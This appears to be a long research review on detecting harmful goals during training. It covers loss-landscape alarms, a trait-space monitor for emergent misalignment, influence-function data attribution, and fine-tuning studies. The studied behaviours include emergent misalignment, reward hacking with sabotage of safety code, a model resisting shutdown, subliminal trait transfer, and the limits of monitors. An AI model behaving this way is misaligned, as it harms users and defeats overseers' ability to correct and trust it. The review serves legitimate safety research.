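A general-purpose alarm has to work even when we don't know the mechanism in advance. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried to do without this knowledge by tracking the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures a solution's complexity. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated its LLC at many checkpoints. They used brief plateaus in the resulting curve to divide training into stages, then looked for changes in the model that matched each stage.

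| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow each token |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use information about position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | The heads that record the previous token formed, and the LLC fell |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from context |
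| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The LLC curve therefore marked the period when the induction circuit formed, although calculating the LLC requires no information about induction heads. Runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages. The fifth stage, which takes up about two thirds of the run, is harder to interpret. Hoogland and colleagues don't claim to have found every interesting change. Little may have changed during this stage, or their measurements may have missed the changes that occurred.

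The researchers also drew the stage boundaries with hindsight, after smoothing the curve. During a live run, developers would know that a plateau had ended only once the curve was moving again. Signs of the induction circuit appeared earlier, in stage 2, when the heads that would later form it began passing information to each other before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in what the heads attended to. But the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had seen how training ended.

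Their second experiment is closer to the problem of goals. A transformer with about 50,000 parameters learned to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. Late in training, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while its LLC fell markedly. A developer watching only the ordinary loss would have seen steady progress. The fall in the LLC was a sign that something else was happening, but the researchers had to test the model on large inputs to find out what.

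In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used susceptibilities to study the same 3-million-parameter language model. Susceptibilities measure how each attention head would respond to a small change in the data. Each token in its context has 16 of them, one per head. The researchers projected these values onto a two-dimensional map and tracked how it changed during training. As the induction circuit formed, tokens that complete a repeated pattern separated from the rest. The average susceptibility of these tokens had begun to rise slowly around step 2,000, thousands of steps before most of the improvement in the model's ability to learn from context.

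The map also showed a structure that Wang and colleagues weren't looking for. Tokens such as spaces and line breaks formed a separate cluster when they followed other spaces. The researchers call this cluster the "spacing fin". Tokens farther out along the fin had more spaces before them, which suggests that the model had learned to count spaces. Researchers had missed this in three earlier studies of the same model. It is encouraging that the method can find an unknown structure, but Wang and colleagues still can't completely explain how this one works. Even if an alarm had gone off when the fin began to form, nobody could have determined its purpose from the internal mechanism, and they could only have guessed it from the tokens in the fin.

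### A test on a billion-parameter model

A two-layer model is a very easy case. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a harder test on Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 published training checkpoints. Each of its 16 layers has eight attention heads and one block that processes each position separately, for a total of 144 components. The researchers asked whether the geometry around a component's weights changes when the component's causal role in a computation changes.

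They chose bracket matching because the right answer is always known. The model reads a string of nested brackets and must predict which kind of bracket closes next. Pythia-1B is mediocre at this, with 59.5 percent accuracy on strings with four types of bracket. In most of its errors, it predicts an opening bracket, which is usually a legal continuation too.

Ji and colleagues first identified the circuit without using geometry. They switched off each component in turn, then restored components until the model recovered 80 percent of its preference for the correct bracket. Through further tests, they assigned 26 components to five steps: encoding each bracket, tracking which brackets are open, reading the type needed, converting it to a closing bracket and shaping the final prediction. To check the second step, they removed only the information about open brackets from the components that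 write it. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, whereas removing the same amount of random information barely changed it.

Next they moved each component's weights in random directions and measured how steeply the model's error rose, where "error" means the change from the model's original predictions. They kept the movements small enough to preserve those predictions. At such a scale, the usual method of estimating the LLC moved weights by several times their typical size, which changed what the model was computing.

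They then compared changes in steepness between neighboring checkpoints with changes in the component's causal effect, which is how much the predictions change when the component is switched off. After controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, they found a median rank correlation of 0.51 across the 144 components, where 1 would mean the two sets of changes fall in exactly the same order and 0 would mean they are unrelated. The correlation was positive for 97 percent of components.

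For an alarm, though, we need to know which component is changing. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own causal effect with the median effect across the whole model, the correlation was 0.50, almost as high. So the steepness of a component mostly follows a trend that the whole model shares. They tested two other measures in the same way:

| Change in a component's geometry | Correlation with its own causal effect | Correlation with the model-wide median effect |
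|---|---|---|
| Steepness | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of tightly constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to rescaling its output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The number of constrained directions is the closest of the three measures to the LLC, and it is fairly specific to each component. But it worked mainly on components outside the circuit. Across the 26 components inside the circuit, the correlation between this count and the component's own effect was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by growing stronger along directions that were already constrained, which does not increase the count.

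The last measure records how much the predictions change when a component's output is scaled up or down slightly, and switching the component off is an extreme version of the same change. The high correlation between the two is therefore much less surprising than a link between causal roles and the shape of the loss landscape would be. The correlation is still useful, because small changes are cleaner to measure.

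Redundancy is another problem, because the eight heads in the first layer compensate for one another. Removing all eight together does far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Changes in their combined steepness tracked that sum (0.71) but not the effect of removing them together (0.03). If a harmful disposition were spread across several components in this way, measuring each one separately could badly understate it.

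The results may also depend on the artificial task. At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate ranked components by causal effect fairly well on the bracket strings, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit. They made all these measurements on inputs chosen for a known skill. A developer worried about deception would have to choose inputs that bring it out, and finding those inputs is already much of the problem.

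### Stages in reinforcement learning

An alarm for goals forming during training would also have to work in reinforcement learning, where agents such as the CoinRun player acquire their goals. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that the tradeoff between accuracy and complexity in singular learning theory also holds for an idealized Bayesian learner that chooses policies. Regret, the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best possible one, replaces the loss. They therefore predicted that real training would move through plateaus separated by sudden drops in regret, and that the LLC would rise at each drop.

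They tested this with a simulated mouse on an 11-by-11 grid. In one setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and at a random position in the rest. Training typically went through three phases:

1. The mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It took a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on such a path.
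3. It went straight to the cheese.

Across 25 runs, the average LLC estimate was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. These results matched the prediction, although the theorem covers only the idealized learner.

If training had stopped early, the mouse would still have been heading for the corner, and Elliott and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization often arises this way. But an alarm based on jumps in the LLC would have been little help. The estimate jumped when the mouse began to seek the corner and again when it began to seek the cheese, so a developer who aborted training at the second jump would have prevented the change they wanted. The danger here is that the second transition never happens, which an alarm triggered by jumps can't detect. The jumps also coincided with falls in regret, so in this experiment the LLC gave no warning beyond what regret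 already provided.

Later in the third phase, the LLC gradually fell while the mouse's behavior stayed about the same. Its network was apparently moving to a simpler way of representing the same policy. A sensitive alarm would also detect this kind of reorganization, and someone would have to establish that it was harmless.

### Catching emergent misalignment

The closest thing to a working warning system is a monitor for emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built the monitor and tested it on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

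They started with seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model instructions that expressed it and instructions that contradicted it, then took the average difference in the model's internal activity as the direction for that trait. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every ten steps and recorded how far its activity had moved along each direction. A statistical model trained on other fine-tuning datasets converted these seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its actual rate was above 6 percent.

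On three datasets that the monitor had not seen, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A monitor based on training loss missed 47 percent of the dangerous ones. The choice of traits mattered, because a monitor that used seven random directions instead missed 44 percent.

These are very good numbers, but the monitor gave almost no advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the misaligned behavior crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. This may be acceptable for fine-tuning, since a developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint without losing much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn on average 93 percent of the intended task before emergent misalignment appears. Late warning is less acceptable if the model is an agent that can do damage while it trains.

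The monitor also needs some examples of what it is meant to detect. When Nghiem and colleagues left all the datasets of harmful advice out of its training data, it still missed only 7.6 percent of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out a dataset that encourages dangerous sports, it missed 68 percent, probably because it then had too few examples of misaligned models to learn from. The same type of monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a larger model, Qwen 14B, but recalibrating it on that model reduced the misses to 16.4 percent. Nghiem and colleagues don't claim that it would catch deliberately hidden behavior.

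### How often would an alarm be right?

Nearly half of the checkpoints in that test were dangerous. Harmful changes are presumably much rarer in ordinary training, so developers could put less trust in an alarm there.

Suppose that 1 transition in 1,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 95 percent of harmful transitions but also goes off for 5 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 transitions, 100 are harmful and the detector catches 95 of them. It also goes off for 5 percent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 false alarms. The proportion of alarms that are right is

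95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019

or about 2 percent. The detector is wrong about 53 times for every time it is right.

Better sensitivity would hardly help. If a detector caught every harmful transition but had the same false-alarm rate, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct, a detector with 95 percent sensitivity would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, fifty times lower. The emergent misalignment monitor's accuracy also depends on how common the danger is. In the test, 98 percent of its alarms were correct, but if only 1 checkpoint in 1,000 had been dangerous, the same error rates would have reduced that to about 5 percent.

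Nobody knows the real proportion of harmful transitions, and it surely varies with the training method. Whether false alarms matter also depends on how developers respond to alarms. Having 53 false alarms for each real one may be acceptable if developers respond with a few hours of automated tests, but if they halt a large training run each time, they will soon start ignoring the alarms.

A second test of each alarm could filter out many of the false ones. If this test had the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes were independent, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 real alarms and 250 of the 4,995 false ones. About 27 percent of the confirmed alarms would then be right, and a third independent test would raise this to 87 percent. Two tests that both measure the geometry of the loss landscape would probably make many of the same mistakes. A better second test would examine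 what the new structure does, so being able to interpret a change matters as much as being able to detect it.

### Goals that form gradually

All this assumes that harmful goals form in recognizable transitions. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* said that its agenda could fail if large structures like induction heads form suddenly but almost everything else builds up gradually. It could also fail if transitions happen almost constantly, with no good way to decide which ones deserve attention. A reviewer whose comments were published with the post doubted that transitions should be the central object of study. The reviewer thought singular learning theory's potential to explain generalization was more important, whether or not training proceeds in jumps.

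The evidence so far is mixed on whether structure forms abruptly. Induction heads and the mouse's policies changed quite abruptly. Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually and never completely. In grokking, the general algorithm grew steadily and only the accuracy jumped. Gradual growth can give developers more time to respond if they know what to measure. Otherwise, there may be no single moment that stands out.

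A model's rate of deceptive answers might rise by 0.1 percentage points at every checkpoint, from zero to 3 percent over 30 checkpoints. If developers test each checkpoint on 1,000 questions, random variation near the end is about half a percentage point, which hides the change from one checkpoint to the next. Comparing each checkpoint with the starting model would make the increase obvious.

The emergent misalignment monitor makes this kind of comparison, since it measures how far a model has moved from its original state. But it needs a trustworthy starting point. When Nghiem and colleagues began with models that were already misaligned, the monitor failed to detect them, and recalibration didn't make it reliable. Pre-training starts from random parameters rather than a trustworthy model, and almost everything the model learns will look like a large departure from them.

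## Tracing behavior back to training data

A monitor can show that a model has drifted during training, but not which training examples caused the drift. Data attribution researchers try to find out by asking how the model would behave if a particular example had not been in its training data.

The direct way to measure how a training example affects a model's behavior is to retrain the model without the example and compare. Doing this for every training image in CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 extra training runs. For a language model this is infeasible, so researchers try to estimate the effect from a single training run.

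With good estimates, a developer could explain an output the model has already produced, or predict what would happen if they removed some of the data. They might also forecast a model's disposition before training it. This kind of forecasting would help most with inner alignment, but it has the least evidence behind it.

### The influence function

The standard estimate is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimize R(θ), the average loss over n examples. If we give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, training instead minimizes R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. The influence function estimates how far this moves the minimum from θ̂.

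1. At a minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter) is zero. If the new minimum is at θ̂ + Δ, then ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
2. When ε is small, Δ is small too. Since ∇R is zero at θ̂, its value at θ̂ + Δ is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of how each slope changes as each parameter moves. So HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
3. A measurable behavior f, such as the probability of a certain answer, then changes by about ∇f(θ̂) · Δ.

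Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

I(z) = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last factor describes how the loss on the example depends on the parameters. The inverse Hessian reduces the parameter change in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. The first factor converts the parameter change into a change in behavior. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in behavior is −I(z)/n.

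A simple example uses ten numbers with an average of 5. The model is a single parameter θ, the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)², and the best θ is the average. The behavior being measured is θ itself, so ∇f = 1, and the curvature H is also 1. For the number 14, the gradient of the loss is 5 − 14 = −9, so its influence is 9 and the predicted effect of removing it is −0.9. The other nine numbers add up to 36 and average 4, so the true change is −1.0. The estimate is slightly too small because it uses the curvature from all ten numbers when only nine remain.

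The error grows when we remove more data. If five of the ten numbers average 8, removing all five leaves an average of 2, a change of −3. Adding up their separate influences gives only −1.5.

### Why the formula is hard to justify for neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. In a degenerate direction the curvature is zero, so H has no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training before it converges, at a point where the gradient isn't zero and some curvatures may be negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the formula is undefined under these conditions. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters also has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

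*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied influence functions to deep learning and reported that they worked reasonably well. Even on a network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged, the predicted and actual changes in loss from removing a training example had a correlation of 0.86. Koh and Liang measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters without the example, instead of retraining from scratch.

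Later tests of influence functions gave worse results. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained small networks to classify iris flowers. The rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 when they trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.508 without one. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On ImageNet, the measurements of actual influence from retraining were themselves noisy, so there was no reliable value to compare the estimates with.

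Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explained much of the mismatch. Three causes were responsible for most of it:

- A network retrained from scratch may end at a different solution.
- Damping keeps the estimate close to the original parameters.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining for longer changes the model whether or not anyone removes an example.

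For most networks, the errors from the linear approximation and from inverting the matrix were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, namely how the trained model would change if we adjusted the weight of one example while keeping the model's other predictions, and its parameters, close to their current values.

That is good enough for finding mislabeled data. But for inner alignment we want to know which solution a training run will reach. If a bracket-matching network has learned Equal-Count, we can't infer from the effect of a small adjustment to it whether a fresh run on slightly different data would have learned Nested.

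### Explaining an output

Koh and Liang's most convincing explanation was of errors in a simple model that predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. They had removed most of the children from its training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. The cause wasn't clear from its coefficients, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

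In that case, the researchers knew the cause because they had planted it, but nobody knows the true causes of most language model outputs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using a less compute-intensive approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC. One output studied was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts shared short strings with the refusal, such as "continue existing", but covered unrelated subjects such as Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential text described a man close to death in a desert.

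Larger models generally showed this more abstract pattern. Role-playing behavior depended mostly on training texts that showed or described similar behavior, which Grosse and colleagues took as evidence of imitation rather than sophisticated planning. A developer would want to make this distinction when a model's output expresses a desire to survive. But the evidence is weak, because they calculated influences for the pre-trained models, even though the assistant had also been fine-tuned, and searched only a fraction of the training data. They checked their estimates against the local adjustment described by Bae and colleagues, not against retraining, and expected to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits.

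The following year, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed approximation errors, uncertain convergence, and the more basic problem that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behavior.

A plausible attribution can leave out part of the cause. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identified internal features that become stronger in four models during fine-tuning on harmful data, and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written pages did not produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The harmful subject matter was therefore not sufficient, and the format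 or the machine-written phrasing seems to have mattered. The pages may still have shaped the features during pre-training, but confirming that would require changing the pre-training data.

### Predicting the effect of removing data

Researchers now usually judge attribution methods by retraining. The most common test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same fraction, such as 1 percent.
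2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its loss on a test example.
3. Predict each of those losses by adding up the attribution scores of the examples left out.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, then average it over many test examples.

The score depends only on the order of the predictions, so a method whose predictions are all ten times too small can still get a perfect score of 1. The subsets are also random, whereas a developer would want to remove examples chosen for their influence. A method could be accurate for one kind of removal but not the other.

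*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does much better on this test than earlier methods. It avoids the Hessian by working backward through every step of the actual training run to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would have affected the final result. On a small image network, with 1 percent of CIFAR-10 left out, it scored 0.96, while existing methods scored about 0.25. On a language model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

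These scores depend on removing the randomness from training. Suppose retraining on identical data changes a loss by 0.05 between runs, and leaving out 1 percent of the data changes it by 0.01. No attribution method could then predict an individual run well, because most of the variation doesn't come from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, and predict how that specific run would have gone with some examples missing. Older methods are designed to predict an average over runs, which probably puts them at a disadvantage in this test. To predict the average with MAGIC, a developer would have to repeat the calculation for several random seeds. Even an accurate average would be of limited use for a trait that varies between runs as much as the BERT models' accuracy did.

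The method also becomes less accurate as the fraction of examples removed grows toward 20 percent, because its estimate is linear and the true effect is not. For example, if two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, so each gets a score near zero, but removing both erases the fact.

The last difficulty is that attributing one test result takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. For all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that is 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, not much less than retraining once without each training image. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by measuring weighted combinations of test results, then estimating the individual ones. This could suit work on dispositions, because an average over a thousand prompts is already a weighted combination. A developer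 could attribute the whole average in one backward pass if they could express the disposition as a smooth function of the model's parameters. But for pre-training, a single pass would still take several times as much computation as the original run.

Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes to the data have predictable effects. Ordinary training often isn't, so developers may have to modify it. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and apply attribution only to later steps, which ignores the influence of the earliest data.

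Methods that need less compute have also improved. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse Hessian with random sampling around the trained parameters, similar to the sampling used to estimate the local learning coefficient and susceptibilities. The method therefore doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum, and it can handle models with billions of parameters. Its reported accuracy matches that of the best classical influence functions, so it mainly improves the theory and reduces the compute needed.

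Most methods give each example one score for all of training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Hoogland (2025) argues that this is a mistake, because an example's influence can change sign or peak sharply as a network moves between stages. For example, while a network is learning to distinguish animals from plants, a picture of a robin might help it classify a salmon. Once it starts to distinguish birds from fish, the same picture might make errors on the salmon more likely. Hoogland found such changes in a toy model that learns a hierarchy of categories, and in language models at known stages of development. If an example helped to establish a goal early on, its influence at the end of training might be small or reversed.

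Good LDS results don't guarantee that a method is useful in practice. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic text and finding the source of facts. No method was best at all three, and simpler baselines were sometimes a reasonable alternative. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark made of invented facts, so researchers know which documents a model could have learned each one from.

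### Which examples make a model misaligned?

The most relevant test for inner alignment is whether attribution can find the data behind a harmful disposition. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter open model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 45 percent of unrelated or loosely related questions. The researchers scored each training example by its estimated influence on these answers, removed a fifth of the data and retrained 12 times with different random seeds.

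| Examples removed (20 percent of the data) | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45 percent |
| Random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | About 40 percent |
| Least influential | Almost 55 percent |

So the scores predicted the direction of the change for deliberately chosen removals, across several random seeds. But removing the examples that a standard harmful-text classifier rated most harmful had no significant effect. *Concept Influence* (2026), which covers sycophancy as well as an "evil" trait, also reports that some misaligned examples have more effect than others.

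But removing the most influential examples lowered the rate by only five points. The rest of the data was evidently enough to teach nearly the same disposition. When Paulo and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. This suggests that the examples are redundant and can substitute for one another, so deleting a few bad ones would not fix the model.

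Some of the differences may also come from how well each example teaches the narrow task. Training on the least influential fifth lowered the rate of bad career advice itself, from about 95 percent to just under 80. Paulo and colleagues looked for other properties that might explain the scores but found only moderate correlations with how wrong and how overconfident the advice was, so they can't say what makes an example influential.

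### Predicting a disposition before training

None of these results predicts a model's behavior before it is trained. MAGIC requires a record of a completed training run, and Paulo and colleagues took their gradients from a model that was already misaligned. They sampled its answers, used another model to score them, and calculated which parameter changes would make the misaligned answers more likely.

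In principle, a developer could do something similar before fine-tuning, because the influence formula also applies to examples that aren't yet in the training data. (Other researchers try to forecast the results of fine-tuning from a model's internal activity.) But choosing what to measure would be hard. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the original model gave aligned answers more than 95 percent of the time, so it would produce few misaligned answers to work from. The developer could write some, but would have to know in advance which failure to look for.

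A linear estimate may also fail when training switches from one goal to another. For example, removing a few of the original CoinRun levels would probably not have changed which goal the agent learned, because the data lacked the kind of level that mattered. One could try to estimate the effect of adding such levels, but the calculation would start from an agent that had already learned to run right and would have to predict a different strategy from small changes to that agent.

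A more realistic plan is to use scores from one training run to choose the data for the next. Paulo and colleagues' results suggest this could work if little else changes, since scores from different seeds of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Another model's scores still helped somewhat in choosing which examples to remove, but less than the model's own scores. So if a developer uses a small model to choose data for a larger one, the scores may not carry over.

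## Fine-tuning experiments with surprising results

In several experiments, fine-tuning on narrow or apparently harmless data changed a model's behavior far outside the training topic. The best-known of these results is emergent misalignment. Many of the experiments used commercial language models, so they made generalization a practical question for developers as well as a theoretical one.

### Insecure code

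In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on about 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. The model then gave harmful answers in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. On eight open-ended questions, including how to make a quick buck, about 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original GPT-4o's.

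The experiment had two controls. In the first, the answers to the same requests contained secure code. In the second, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the original questions. The second control is more informative because the model learned to produce the same code as in the main experiment. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code implies bad intentions only when nobody has requested it. As in CoinRun, the main dataset fits two rules, "write flawed code" and "harm the user". The harm rule becomes much less plausible when users ask for insecure code to teach a class.

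The test consists of single answers to single questions, so if a model says that AI should rule over people, we can't infer that it would take any step toward making that happen. The experiment therefore shows that the model is broadly disposed to give harmful answers, but not that it has a harmful goal.

Many datasets besides insecure code have this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set produced more misalignment than insecure code. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries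 far less information than a written answer, so they suspect that the training strengthened something the model could already represent.

Attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment in other models have mostly succeeded, but the size of the effect varies widely. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of behavior, including deception and discrimination. Matched datasets with good answers had almost no effect, so the bad answers caused most of the change. But the misalignment rate of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose only from 13.5 to 13.7 percent. This may be because LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, left untouched many of the components this model uses to combine information across a text.

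Domingues and colleagues also found that the standard eight questions can miss real changes. On average, fine-tuning the eight models on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but increased discriminatory answers on the larger test. Fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions often differed considerably in levels of deception. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

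### Cheating on real programming tasks

Few developers would deliberately train a model on thousands of insecure programs. Reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task, is more realistic because it can arise without anyone wanting it. For example, a model might make a test program exit early so that the test reports success.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in a setting close to the company's own training. They gave a pre-trained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real tasks where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and became misaligned in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time. Further training on human feedback made the model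 behave well in ordinary conversations, but some misalignment remained in other contexts.

Sabotage is closer to evidence about goals than questionnaire answers are, because it involves choosing actions that serve an end the user doesn't share. But each test covered only one task, so the results don't establish that the model would pursue the same end across many tasks. The documents about cheating also made the setup less natural than the programming tasks.

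Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained a model to cheat on coding problems. The model showed no misalignment on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In both experiments, learning to cheat affected more than programming, though the effect spread to different extents.

### From a few facts to a whole character

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that even harmless training data could have this kind of effect, which they called "weird generalization". One dataset had 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Each question came with an unusual formatting instruction, and the researchers mixed these questions with 3,000 ordinary examples. Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 models trained on this mixture behaved normally without the instruction.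 With it, the models gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time, and 11 percent of their answers to the emergent misalignment questions were misaligned.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by describing the telegraph as a recent invention.

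Someone checking the Hitler dataset one answer at a time would find nothing to remove, because the answers identify him only in combination. Training on unusual tastes can have a similar effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular preferences in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became broadly misaligned, but training on popular preferences did not have this effect.

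These results suggest that a model can learn a whole character from a few of its traits. They are weaker evidence about goals, since a model that calls itself Hitler only when the prompt contains a formatting instruction may just be playing a role.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training data that have no apparent connection to it. This occurs during distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). The researchers gave a teacher a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the remaining sequences. That student named owls as its favorite animal more often than a control student trained on numbers from a model without the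 trait. Misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced subliminal learning with 10,000 number sequences per trait. In the strongest case, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favorite politician about 78 percent of the time, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals. The effect was smaller in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral model.

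Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect subliminal learning between models with the same starting weights. Under certain conditions, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's. In their experiments, they found no transfer between independently initialized models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared base is very helpful but not strictly necessary. They trained many small students and counted those that preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control did.

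| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 percent | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 percent | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 percent | 0.8 points |

Researchers still disagree about how the numbers carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's preference shifts its number probabilities in essentially arbitrary ways that only a student with similar internal structure can decode. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in earlier experiments. But Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, matching only how often the teacher used each one, and these kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. The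 mechanism may therefore depend on the model.

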